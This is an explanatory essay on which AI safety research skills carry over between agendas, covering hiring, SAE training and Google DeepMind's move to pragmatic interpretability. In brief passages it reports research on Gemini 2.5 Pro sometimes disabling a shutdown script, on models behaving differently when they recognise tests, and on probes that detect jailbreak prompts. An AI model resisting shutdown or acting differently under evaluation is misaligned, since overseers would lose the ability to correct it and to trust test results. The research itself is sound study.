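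Most experienced researchers combine more than one type. In early 2024, safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted Iterators, followed by Amplifiers. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators but had little need for another Connector, since most had formed around one Connector's ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Academics valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did. Iterators were still the most sought after in late 2025, although most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more experimental work.

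The types also differ in how easily people bring their skills from other fields. Yams and colleagues write that organisations often succeed in hiring Amplifiers who have little experience of AI safety. Iterators from outside can need six months or more of further training. Hiring a Connector from outside is nearly impossible, because the only good training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. This evidence concerns people entering the field, not people changing agenda within it, but it suggests that management skill carries over more easily than experimental skill, and that the ability to set an agenda carries over least.

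Employers were more specific about what candidates lacked. In the first round, people at the large companies stressed software development, since even good programmers can get lost in their large codebases. Growing organisations had trouble finding managers. Several of them noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and chose candidates who worked well with others over those with strong opinions about strategy. In the second round, MATS found that technical candidates needed deeper training in machine learning. They also needed to navigate large production codebases, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and judge how carefully to write code, since an experiment that will run once needs less care than a tool that others will use for years.

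This list is fairly encouraging for someone changing agenda because, apart from research taste, most of the gaps are in skills that any large experimental team uses. But the interviewees mostly ran experimental teams, and the 2024 report deliberately concentrated on work with current machine learning methods, citing few openings for theorists working on anything else. The interviews therefore provide hardly any information about how much proof or conceptual work matters in agent foundations.

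Another problem with interviews is that employers describe what they need for their existing plans. One reader of the 2024 report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector with a good new idea might start an organisation instead of joining one, and no hiring manager would count that as a vacancy. The writers replied that they had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations.

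Counting hires can also greatly understate a skill's weight. A reader from Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the report's emphasis on Iterators, saying that the team considered managers its most important hires at the time and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. One of the report's writers answered that a manager, or Amplifier, makes room for five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for roughly half of what the team produces. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. Amplifiers would then make up about a sixth of the hires but, by the writer's estimate, account for about half of the output.

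It is also unclear how well employers predict their own needs. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 findings, MATS said it had not done so formally but thought the three types had held up. A better test would compare what a team says it wants with the people it hires over the following year.

### Counting the openings nearby

The latest estimates of how many people work on each agenda date from 2025 and use two very different methods. Arb Research estimated full-time workers for most of the agendas in their review, after spending about two hours on each entry. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) instead lists organisations and assigns each to one category. It counts 67 active organisations in technical AI safety, with 604 full-time staff. The category totals in the table below are sums of its entries.

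| Agenda | Full-time workers, Arb Research | Full-time staff, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Active organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 100–200 on reverse engineering, 50–100 on sparse coding | 122 | 10 |
| Evaluation | more than 100 on capabilities alone | 100 | 3 |
| Control | 5–50 | 11 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | no total; 1–10 on tiling agents, 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda | 8 | 3 |
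| Debate | no estimate | no category | – |

Tiling agents are AI systems that keep their goals when they modify themselves or build successors. The learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two agents to be aligned. Both topics are closely related to agent foundations.

Interpretability has many employers by the standards of this field. The ten organisations include companies, non-profits and university groups, so a researcher who leaves one has nine others to approach. Agent foundations has three organisations, with five, two and one staff. It had more jobs until 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its technical research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 10 people for MIRI, more than the three remaining organisations combined. With so few employers, one organisation's change of plan can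 remove most of the jobs.

The number of existing jobs is only a rough guide to the number of openings. Staff numbers in technical AI safety had grown by about 21% a year, according to the analysis. If interpretability and agent foundations both grew at that rate, interpretability would gain about 26 jobs in a year and agent foundations fewer than two. Turnover would add openings in both. Many people also compete for interpretability jobs, so having more openings doesn't necessarily make it easy for a particular person to get one.

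Both sets of estimates could be badly wrong. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising with each revision, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. The list also omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Placing each organisation in a single category causes further errors. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company has several other alignment teams. Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts as "miscellaneous". All 50 people at AISI count as evaluators, which hides its work on debate. Arb Research's categories are finer, but a researcher who trains SAEs to find circuits could appear under both sparse coding and reverse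 engineering, so adding up the entries would count some people twice.

Estimates for the large companies vary even more. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, gives the count as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI. The *Field Growth Analysis* counts 15 at OpenAI. Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes, since the column's figure may cover policy staff and people who deal with misuse. All of these totals could be off by at least a factor of two, and those for OpenAI by more. The gap between interpretability and agent foundations is much larger than a factor of two, so most of these errors would not erase it.

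A researcher's job market is also wider than one agenda, because teams on other agendas may want a similar mix of skills. *Skill Remoteness and Post-layoff Labor Market Outcomes* (Macaluso, 2025) combined skill distance and available jobs in a single measure for American workers. This measure, local skill remoteness, is how different the skills of a worker's last job are from those of all other jobs in the same local labour market. Laid-off workers with more remote skills had persistently lower earnings and were more likely to change occupation or move away. The working-paper version (Macaluso, 2023) put the difference in earnings between workers above and below median remoteness at more than $10,000 over four years.

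For alignment researchers, the simplest equivalent is to set a maximum distance and count the openings within it. Based on the three tags used earlier, an AI company employee who accepts a distance of up to 0.1 could count AISI's 215 postings over three years, or about 70 a year, but none of the 171 from the other public bodies. This count unrealistically assumes that every posting has its employer's average mix. A researcher with the individual postings could calculate a distance for each one.

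A thin market also makes job searches longer. Bárány and Holzheu (2025), in *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization*, studied American and French workers and found that specialised jobs have lopsided skill requirements and few similar openings nearby. Workers displaced from these jobs took longer to find work, but earned more once they did, because they were more productive in jobs that suited them. An agent foundations researcher who is able to wait may therefore do better to hold out for one of the few close matches than to take the first experimental job offered.

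Job advertisements are least useful where there are the fewest employers. MATS found that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust, and an organisation with two staff may never post a vacancy. Funding for independent work is not an easy substitute, because the funders interviewed in 2024 preferred proposals on a few established agendas to new and speculative ones. If there are only three organisations to consider, a researcher can write to each and ask whether it expects to hire.

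## Widely used skills: machine learning engineering, experiment design and technical writing

Machine learning engineering, experiment design and technical writing are probably the most portable skills in alignment, but parts of each are useful only in certain agendas, to certain employers or for certain readers.

### Machine learning engineering

| Part | Where it has most weight | What a newcomer has to relearn |
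|---|---|---|
| Running and fine-tuning models | Interpretability, evaluation, oversight, control | Software for editing activations, or for testing agents |
| Data pipelines | Interpretability (activations), evaluation (questions and transcripts) | What a bad record looks like |
| Debugging | Every agenda that runs code | Which results look suspicious |
| Distributed training | SAEs for large models, reinforcement learning | The employer's cluster and in-house tools |

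Running and fine-tuning models carries over best. In 2026 UK AISI advertised jobs on a team that studies how to keep evaluation and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent. The advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, requires research scientists to have hands-on experience with language models, which can come from evaluating them, fine-tuning them, building monitors or auditing. The *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, for the institute's Alignment Red Team, requires at least one substantial project in safety, security or alignment that involved engineering, experiment design and analysis.

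Data pipelines differ more between agendas. Anthropic's interpretability engineers collect and shuffle petabytes of activations. For evaluators who generate test questions, the hard part is more likely to be judging whether the questions are good.

Debugging skill is harder to transfer than it looks, because many machine learning faults produce a plausible number instead of an error message. For example, prompting an open model in the wrong chat format may lower its performance only slightly. Reading the data and testing on a tiny case are useful everywhere, but knowing which numbers look wrong takes experience with similar experiments.

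Skill in distributed training carries over between large employers. Anthropic tells applicants that training dictionary learning models, which include SAEs, looks a lot like pretraining a language model, since both require jobs that run stably across thousands of chips. It asks for at least five to ten years of experience building software but doesn't require research experience. Small teams seldom train anything on that scale, so the skill is much less useful there.

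Writing throwaway research code also takes different engineering skills from writing production code that has to last. UK AISI asks its research scientists for research-code skills and its research engineers for production-code skills.

Employers told MATS that nobody outside the leading AI companies can study production safety work. That seems right about testing how a safety change affects the rest of a live product, since outsiders don't have one. But an engineer can learn to navigate a huge codebase at any large software company, and MATS's interviewees suggested that training programmes could teach some of this by letting fellows submit changes to a shared codebase. Production experience from one AI company is therefore probably very useful at another and much less useful at a small non-profit.

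Engineering matters little in proof-based agendas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research, looks for a strong background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and treats experience with machine learning experiments as a plus. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) told newcomers that first-year university mathematics is enough to start deep learning research, and that coding is a much more important prerequisite. But he wrote that alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skill.

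### Experiment design

Good experimenters think of rival explanations, compare their results with baselines, control confounders and stop when a project isn't working. Thinking of rival explanations matters most in interpretability and auditing, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model might have been trying to preserve itself or been confused by instructions to finish the problems and also allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion, and when the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. An interpretability team ran this experiment, which needed no access to model internals.

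A baseline shows what would have happened without the new method. Google DeepMind's team tries simple methods such as prompting first, and turns to complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. Random variation is another useful baseline. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to plan AI experiments, which a coding agent ran within a budget of 40 hours on one chip. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Experts also typically changed one thing per experiment. The tasks ranged from selecting training data to defending models against adversarial prompts, so these habits are useful well beyond one agenda.

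When to stop depends more on the agenda. Google DeepMind's team sets two-week deadlines, much like Nanda's sprints, and advises extending one at most once. But researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything they could test. Google DeepMind's team explains that people with early access to new models are likely to find something interesting, so they need to worry less about failing fast. In agent foundations, two weeks without a theorem is weak evidence that a project is failing. A researcher who changes agenda can therefore keep the habit of setting deadlines but has to reconsider their length. Nanda's guide *How I Think About My Research Process* has a similar limit, since he wrote it for interpretability and hoped it would also be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops.

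A confounder is something that varies with the thing under study and could explain the result instead. Finding confounders takes both general care and knowledge of the method, as two designs of the same experiment illustrate.

### One experiment, designed twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests more often when it believes it is being tested. The researcher gives the model the same requests with and without an intervention meant to encourage that belief, and compares how often it refuses. The intervention can be a change to the model's activations or a sentence in the prompt.

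For the activations, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, one beginning "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and the other "You are talking to a real user:". As in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts, the researcher takes the average difference in activations, here at one layer:

v = average of (activations on evaluator prompt − activations on user prompt)

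While the model answers the harmful requests, its activations h become h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the push. This technique is called steering. The two designs then match step by step:

| Step | Change to the activations | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards "test" | Add λv | Add "This is an evaluation" |
| Push the other way | Subtract λv | Add "This is not an evaluation" |
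| Placebo | Add a random direction of the same length | Add a neutral sentence of similar length |
| Rival explanation | Add a direction for wanting to please | Ask the model to be careful, without mentioning tests |
| Check for damage | Compare scores on ordinary questions | Compare scores on ordinary questions |

Researchers can easily forget to test a rival explanation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered one model with directions for scheming and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both directions produced similar increases in the model's awareness of being evaluated. A researcher who had tried only the scheming direction might have attributed the whole effect to scheming.

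Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of push on one model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They had trained the model to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, which let them count those answers. The table shows, for four sets of prompts, the percentage of answers that contained the symbol.

| Prompts | No push | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards test | Steered towards real use |
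|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

The sentences in the prompt had much larger effects on most of these sets, but that doesn't prove they changed the model's belief more. The researchers had taught the model its rule with fictional documents about AI systems that print § when they believe they are being tested, so telling it "this is a test" comes close to asking for the symbol.

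The wording also mattered. When the researchers told the model that it was deployed, but not that it wasn't being tested, it still printed § on 98.3% of the exam questions. They point out that a model can be deployed and tested at the same time. Someone used to writing evaluation prompts might have expected this problem.

A different weakness of steering is that it may push the model towards certain words without changing the information it reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this with models trained to keep a running record of a changing state. The researchers altered the model's internal representation of one recorded state, left the visible text unchanged, and checked whether the next step followed from the altered state. It did in that case, but they caution that not every edit that changes behaviour does so by changing the information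 the model reasons from.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations. One probe scored 0.931 on the reasoning problems (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.477 on users' conversations. All the reasoning prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973. Catching this confounder required checking the prompts and a second dataset, but no special knowledge of model internals.

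A researcher switching between the two designs keeps the question, the outcome measure and the reasons for each control, but needs new practical knowledge. For example, Donnelly and colleagues steered activations towards "test" at six layers between 8 and 28, with a strength of 10% of the activations' size at each layer. They chose these settings on separate data, and an evaluator would need time or a colleague's help to learn how to choose them.

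### Technical writing

Alignment researchers write papers, forum posts, safety cases and policy memos. Each requires them to decide exactly what they are claiming, show how well the evidence supports it, and arrange the argument for a particular reader. The first two skills carry over well between agendas, but the third depends on knowing who the readers are and what they will accept as proof.

Papers are for specialists, who expect baselines, error estimates and enough detail to repeat the work. A forum post can present an early result or a conjecture if the writer says clearly how uncertain it is, and readers often respond with objections within days. Both are common in the experimental agendas, and Anthropic expects its alignment researchers to contribute to papers, blog posts and talks.

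A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and its readers look for the weakest step. UK AISI's transparency researchers may review developers' safety cases before deployment decisions, so the institute wants scientists who can find flaws in safety claims. Reviewing and writing safety cases matter most in evaluation and control. In its advertisement for *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a team that works out how AI agents could cause harm, UK AISI counts experience of threat models, risk analyses or safety cases from cybersecurity, national security or any other field. The institute evidently thinks this kind of writing carries over between fields, and it lists hands-on work with language models only as a bonus.

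Policy memos are the hardest for researchers to write well, because their readers usually can't check the technical evidence and need to know what to do. MATS's interviewees said governance work is largely explaining technical issues to non-experts, and that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government institutions work. A clear memo is of little use if it goes to an agency with no power to act on it. Ngo similarly advises people who want to influence AI companies to make a specific request, set out the steps, and name a person who has agreed to lead the work.

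In proof-based agendas, every step of a proof has to hold, whereas readers of an experimental paper can accept a result with known gaps. Ngo thinks junior researchers should assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, with threat modelling as the main exception. People in agent foundations who value a good definition for its own sake would disagree, so an essay that impresses one team may count for little with another.

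### Is research taste general?

Research taste is one of a researcher's most valuable skills. It carries over to any agenda if it is a general ability, but researchers have to rebuild it after each move if it is mostly knowledge of what has failed in one agenda.

The best argument that research taste carries over between subjects is that good experimenters do much the same things in any subject. They run a small test before a large one, look for other explanations and drop projects that aren't making progress. None of the habits that Jaffe and Sherburn saw in the strongest experts depends on a particular topic. UK AISI requires good taste and defines it without naming a subject. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers report that their tastes transferred well to other safety problems, though they were describing their own success.

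The best argument against it is that researchers acquire taste by watching many ideas fail, and since most failures are never published, newcomers can't catch up by reading. *A Model of Research Skill*, a study based on interviews with successful researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming because the feedback is worse. An experiment may give an answer within a day, but it can take months to learn whether a project was a good choice. This would explain why Nanda expects people from other fields to relearn some of their instincts, and why employers told MATS in 2024 that they could rarely hire someone from outside to set a safety agenda.

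Measurements of taste give both sides some support. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained AI models to predict scientists' judgements of research. A model trained on all fields predicted judgements of feasibility in biology with 56.7% accuracy, and one trained only on biology scored 5.4 percentage points higher. In fields with little data, such as chemistry and medicine, the general model sometimes did better. A model trained only on judgements of novelty was 64% accurate on novelty in biology but 45% accurate on feasibility, which suggests that taste consists of several separate abilities. But these are statistical models of people's ratings and may not learn the way people do.

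Jaffe and Sherburn chose experts with directly related research experience and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They evidently thought such knowledge mattered, but they tested no outsiders, so their study doesn't measure how much. When they hid the scoring method from two AI models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level, although with so few tasks the drops could be due to chance. Researchers who move to an agenda without an agreed measure of progress may similarly lose some of their judgement.

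The two cases mostly concern different decisions. Researchers get quick feedback when they choose the next experiment, and they use habits common to the experimental agendas, so that part of taste probably carries over well among them. Choosing a project depends more on knowing what others have tried, and newcomers will probably need to rely on colleagues for that knowledge at first. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this, which could give the same researchers one problem from their own agenda and one from another and compare the results.

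### How a hiring lead can test for portable skills

A hiring lead can separate skill from familiarity with particular tools by setting two similar tasks, one with tools the candidate knows and one with tools they have never used. For engineering, each task could be to find the fault in a training run that finishes normally but gives a wrong result. If the candidate needs 40 minutes with a familiar library and 60 with a new one, most of their skill carries over. If the second task takes all day, their speed on the first came mainly from knowing the tools. Candidates should have the documentation and coding assistants they would use at work.

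The lead can test experiment design by asking an interpretability researcher to turn a steering experiment into a prompt experiment, or an evaluator to do the reverse. A good answer keeps the same question and placebo, and identifies confounders that the new method introduces. The lead shouldn't penalise an evaluator for not knowing which layers to steer, since a colleague can explain that.

Tests of AI systems suggest ways to examine taste. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents propose five inexpensive experiments, and the test penalises predictable proposals and confident mistakes about what they will show. A candidate could propose five experiments too, and then estimate the chance of success for several that the team has run but not published. The lead can score each estimate as

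(p − outcome)²

where p is the candidate's probability and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A candidate who gives 90% to an experiment that failed scores 0.81, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Using experiments from both the old agenda and the new one shows how much of the candidate's judgement carries over.

Such scores are unreliable unless the test has many questions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes an AI system that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only ten pairs, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 16 percentage points, which is more than the system's 13.6-point advantage. A candidate's explanations are probably more informative than the score.

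For writing, the lead can give the researcher one finding with weak evidence and ask for a paper abstract and a half-page memo to an official. The memo should be easier to read than the abstract without making the finding sound more certain.

A short work trial can show most of this, but not whether someone chooses good projects. In 2022, ARC followed its interviews with a paid day of sample work and preferred a longer trial where possible. Most of its team now start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. Some of MATS's interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people. But employers also found that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. To judge how well someone chooses projects, the lead needs a trusted reference, which employers already rely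 on most. The lead should ask the referee whose idea the project was, because a good paper on a supervisor's idea is better evidence that someone can carry out a project than that they can choose one.

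## Sparse autoencoder training: what remains useful outside interpretability

Much of what SAE researchers know is useful to anyone who works with model internals, and some of it is useful to any experimental team. But a few of the skills needed for the hardest parts of the job have almost no use outside SAE work.

### How researchers train an SAE

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. If only a few concepts are active at a time, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find the directions without labeling concepts in advance.

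Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start by running the model on a lot of text and recording its activations at one layer, with one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens for one set of SAEs, and a small model whose vectors contain 2,304 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing those activations would take about 2.3 terabytes. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on one chip.

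An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z with one number for each of the SAE's units, and the decoder uses z to build a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction. Units usually far outnumber dimensions, by 32 to 1 in Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs.

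Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the numbers in z multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses.

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, the offset b_pre is zero, and three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the loss depends on z as follows:

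| z | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The third and fourth rows both reconstruct x perfectly, but using one unit gives a lower loss than using two. The lowest loss comes from a slightly wrong reconstruction, because the penalty pulls every active unit towards zero. If λ were 10, switching all the units off would give the lowest loss. In the first row, the encoder just copies the decoder's directions, and all three units respond to x, so the encoder also has to learn offsets that keep the first two inactive.

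Most newer variants replace this penalty with another way of keeping z sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero. In the example, TopK with k = 1 would keep only the 5, without shrinking it, and reconstruct x exactly. BatchTopK picks the largest values across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more units than others. JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold below which it stays off. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller SAEs inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

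Large SAEs also tend to fill up with dead units, which never activate. A unit that is always off has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no basis for adjusting its weights and it stays off. Gao and colleagues counted a unit as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found that up to 90% of units could die if they did nothing about it. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and added an auxiliary loss:

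L_total = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is the error left by the active units, ê is a reconstruction of that error from some of the dead units, and α is a small constant. The second term gives dead units a training signal. In the largest SAE, which had 16 million units and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% of the units were dead.

Researchers still use this recipe. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) sets α to 1/32 and reports at most 3 dead units out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, still finds many dead units when very few units are active at once.

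### How they judge the result

The simplest score is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (SAE's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A good reconstruction can still lose something the model needs. To check, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with setting GPT-4's activations to zero, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the lost performance, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

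Neither score measures whether the units mean anything. Other tests measure whether a few units can identify a labelled concept, whether a language model can predict when a unit will activate from a written description of it, and whether editing units changes one fact without changing related ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six such tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two that measure the effect of removing selected units failed badly, and at some settings their scores fell as training continued. The best test used 113 datasets to measure how well a few units classify text. A difference of only about 0.008 between two single runs of that test is enough to be reliable.

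Choosing between similar SAEs is difficult. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 measurements showed differences between the versions that could be distinguished from random variation. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher's reputation for tuning SAEs well may therefore be partly due to luck.

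### Which parts of the work carry over

| Know-how | Main uses outside SAE training |
|---|---|
| Collecting, storing and shuffling activations | Probes, monitors, model diffing; partly, any large data pipeline |
| Probing | Monitoring for misuse or deception, auditing |
| Steering | Evaluations, auditing, control of fine-tuning |
| Checking for spurious correlations | Any agenda that uses labelled data |
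| Tuning sparsity against reconstruction | Close relatives of SAEs |
| Reviving dead units | Close relatives of SAEs |

Collecting activations involves many small decisions that also affect probes, such as which layer to read, which token to use and how to format the prompts. Storing the activations can also take an enormous amount of space. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce one public collection of SAEs and related models. Handling that much data is a skill many employers want, including those with no interest in activations.

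SAE researchers regularly use probing and steering, because they test each SAE feature by checking which concept it detects and what increasing its activation does. Both methods require access to model internals but not an SAE, so researchers can keep using them with directions from other sources.

Tuning sparsity is a much narrower skill. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that the largest workable learning rate falls with the square root of the number of units. A researcher who moves to evaluations has no use for that fact. But the method behind it, trying many settings on small SAEs and extrapolating to large ones, is standard in machine learning engineering.

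Some techniques for reviving dead units are useful elsewhere, but mostly in closely related work. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the auxiliary loss to transcoders, which imitate part of a model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the vectors that represent whole sentences in search and similar applications. Engineers who train mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes to only a few parts of the network, face a related problem when some parts stop receiving tokens. An SAE specialist would recognise the problem but would have to learn a different solution.

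### A test of SAEs against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts from users who intended harm. These included prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's refusals. The team expected a probe built from a few SAE units to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activation and so is more able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

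The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test on unfamiliar prompts used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar set 3,850. All the probes read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

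The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE unit did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes with more units came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

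Another comparison suggested one reason. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. Scores barely changed on training prompts but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs had apparently discarded information the probe needed. The researchers could not rule out other explanations. For instance, "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and the SAEs may contain units for misleading patterns as well as useful ones.

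The SAEs helped the team find a fault in the data. One of the units that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the linear probes. The final comparison was therefore somewhat unfair to SAEs, although Smith and colleagues thought simpler methods might have exposed the same faults.

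A result on one concept in one model is weak evidence against a whole technique, and SAEs could hardly do better than a linear probe that was already almost perfect. Smith and colleagues agreed that their result alone would not justify a change of direction. But other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority while keeping SAEs as a tool.

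One reader objected that the test favoured probes from the start. An SAE is supposed to find the concepts a model uses, and the model's concept may differ slightly from "harmful intent" as people label it. The reader suggested testing instead whether SAEs can predict what the model will do next, such as refuse. That would be a fairer test of understanding, but a company that needs a monitor for harmful prompts still has to choose the method that detects them best. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

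Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that SAEs have an advantage when nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted pattern. Marks and colleagues had used SAE units to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any examples that separated the two. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting certain words also worked well in that case.

### What the team did next

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction more fully. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it would have progressed faster by testing them on practical tasks than by improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs had proved good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept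 they were looking for.

The team's main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

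Google DeepMind's companion piece lists problems the team now considers promising, including probes for monitoring that need little compute, explanations of suspicious behaviour, comparisons of models before and after training, and the study of written reasoning. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model before and after it was trained to reason. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. The researchers then had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which they triggered by steering. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

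The team named five strengths that it had brought from its earlier work:

- manipulating model internals
- investigating one question about a model in depth
- forming and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer
- picking out the main causes of a particular behaviour
- using tools that suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of

Most of the five items on the list are forms of experiment design, and none is skill at tuning SAEs. Google DeepMind accepted that the third is "hardly unique to interpretability".

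This is the clearest published case of a whole team changing agenda, but it is weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears. The Google DeepMind researchers judged their own success, and they had chosen their new problems partly to suit their strengths. Nobody gave the same problems to a team of evaluators or oversight researchers for comparison. The DeepMind team also kept their employer, colleagues, computing power and access to unreleased models. Someone who left for a small non-profit would lose most of those advantages.

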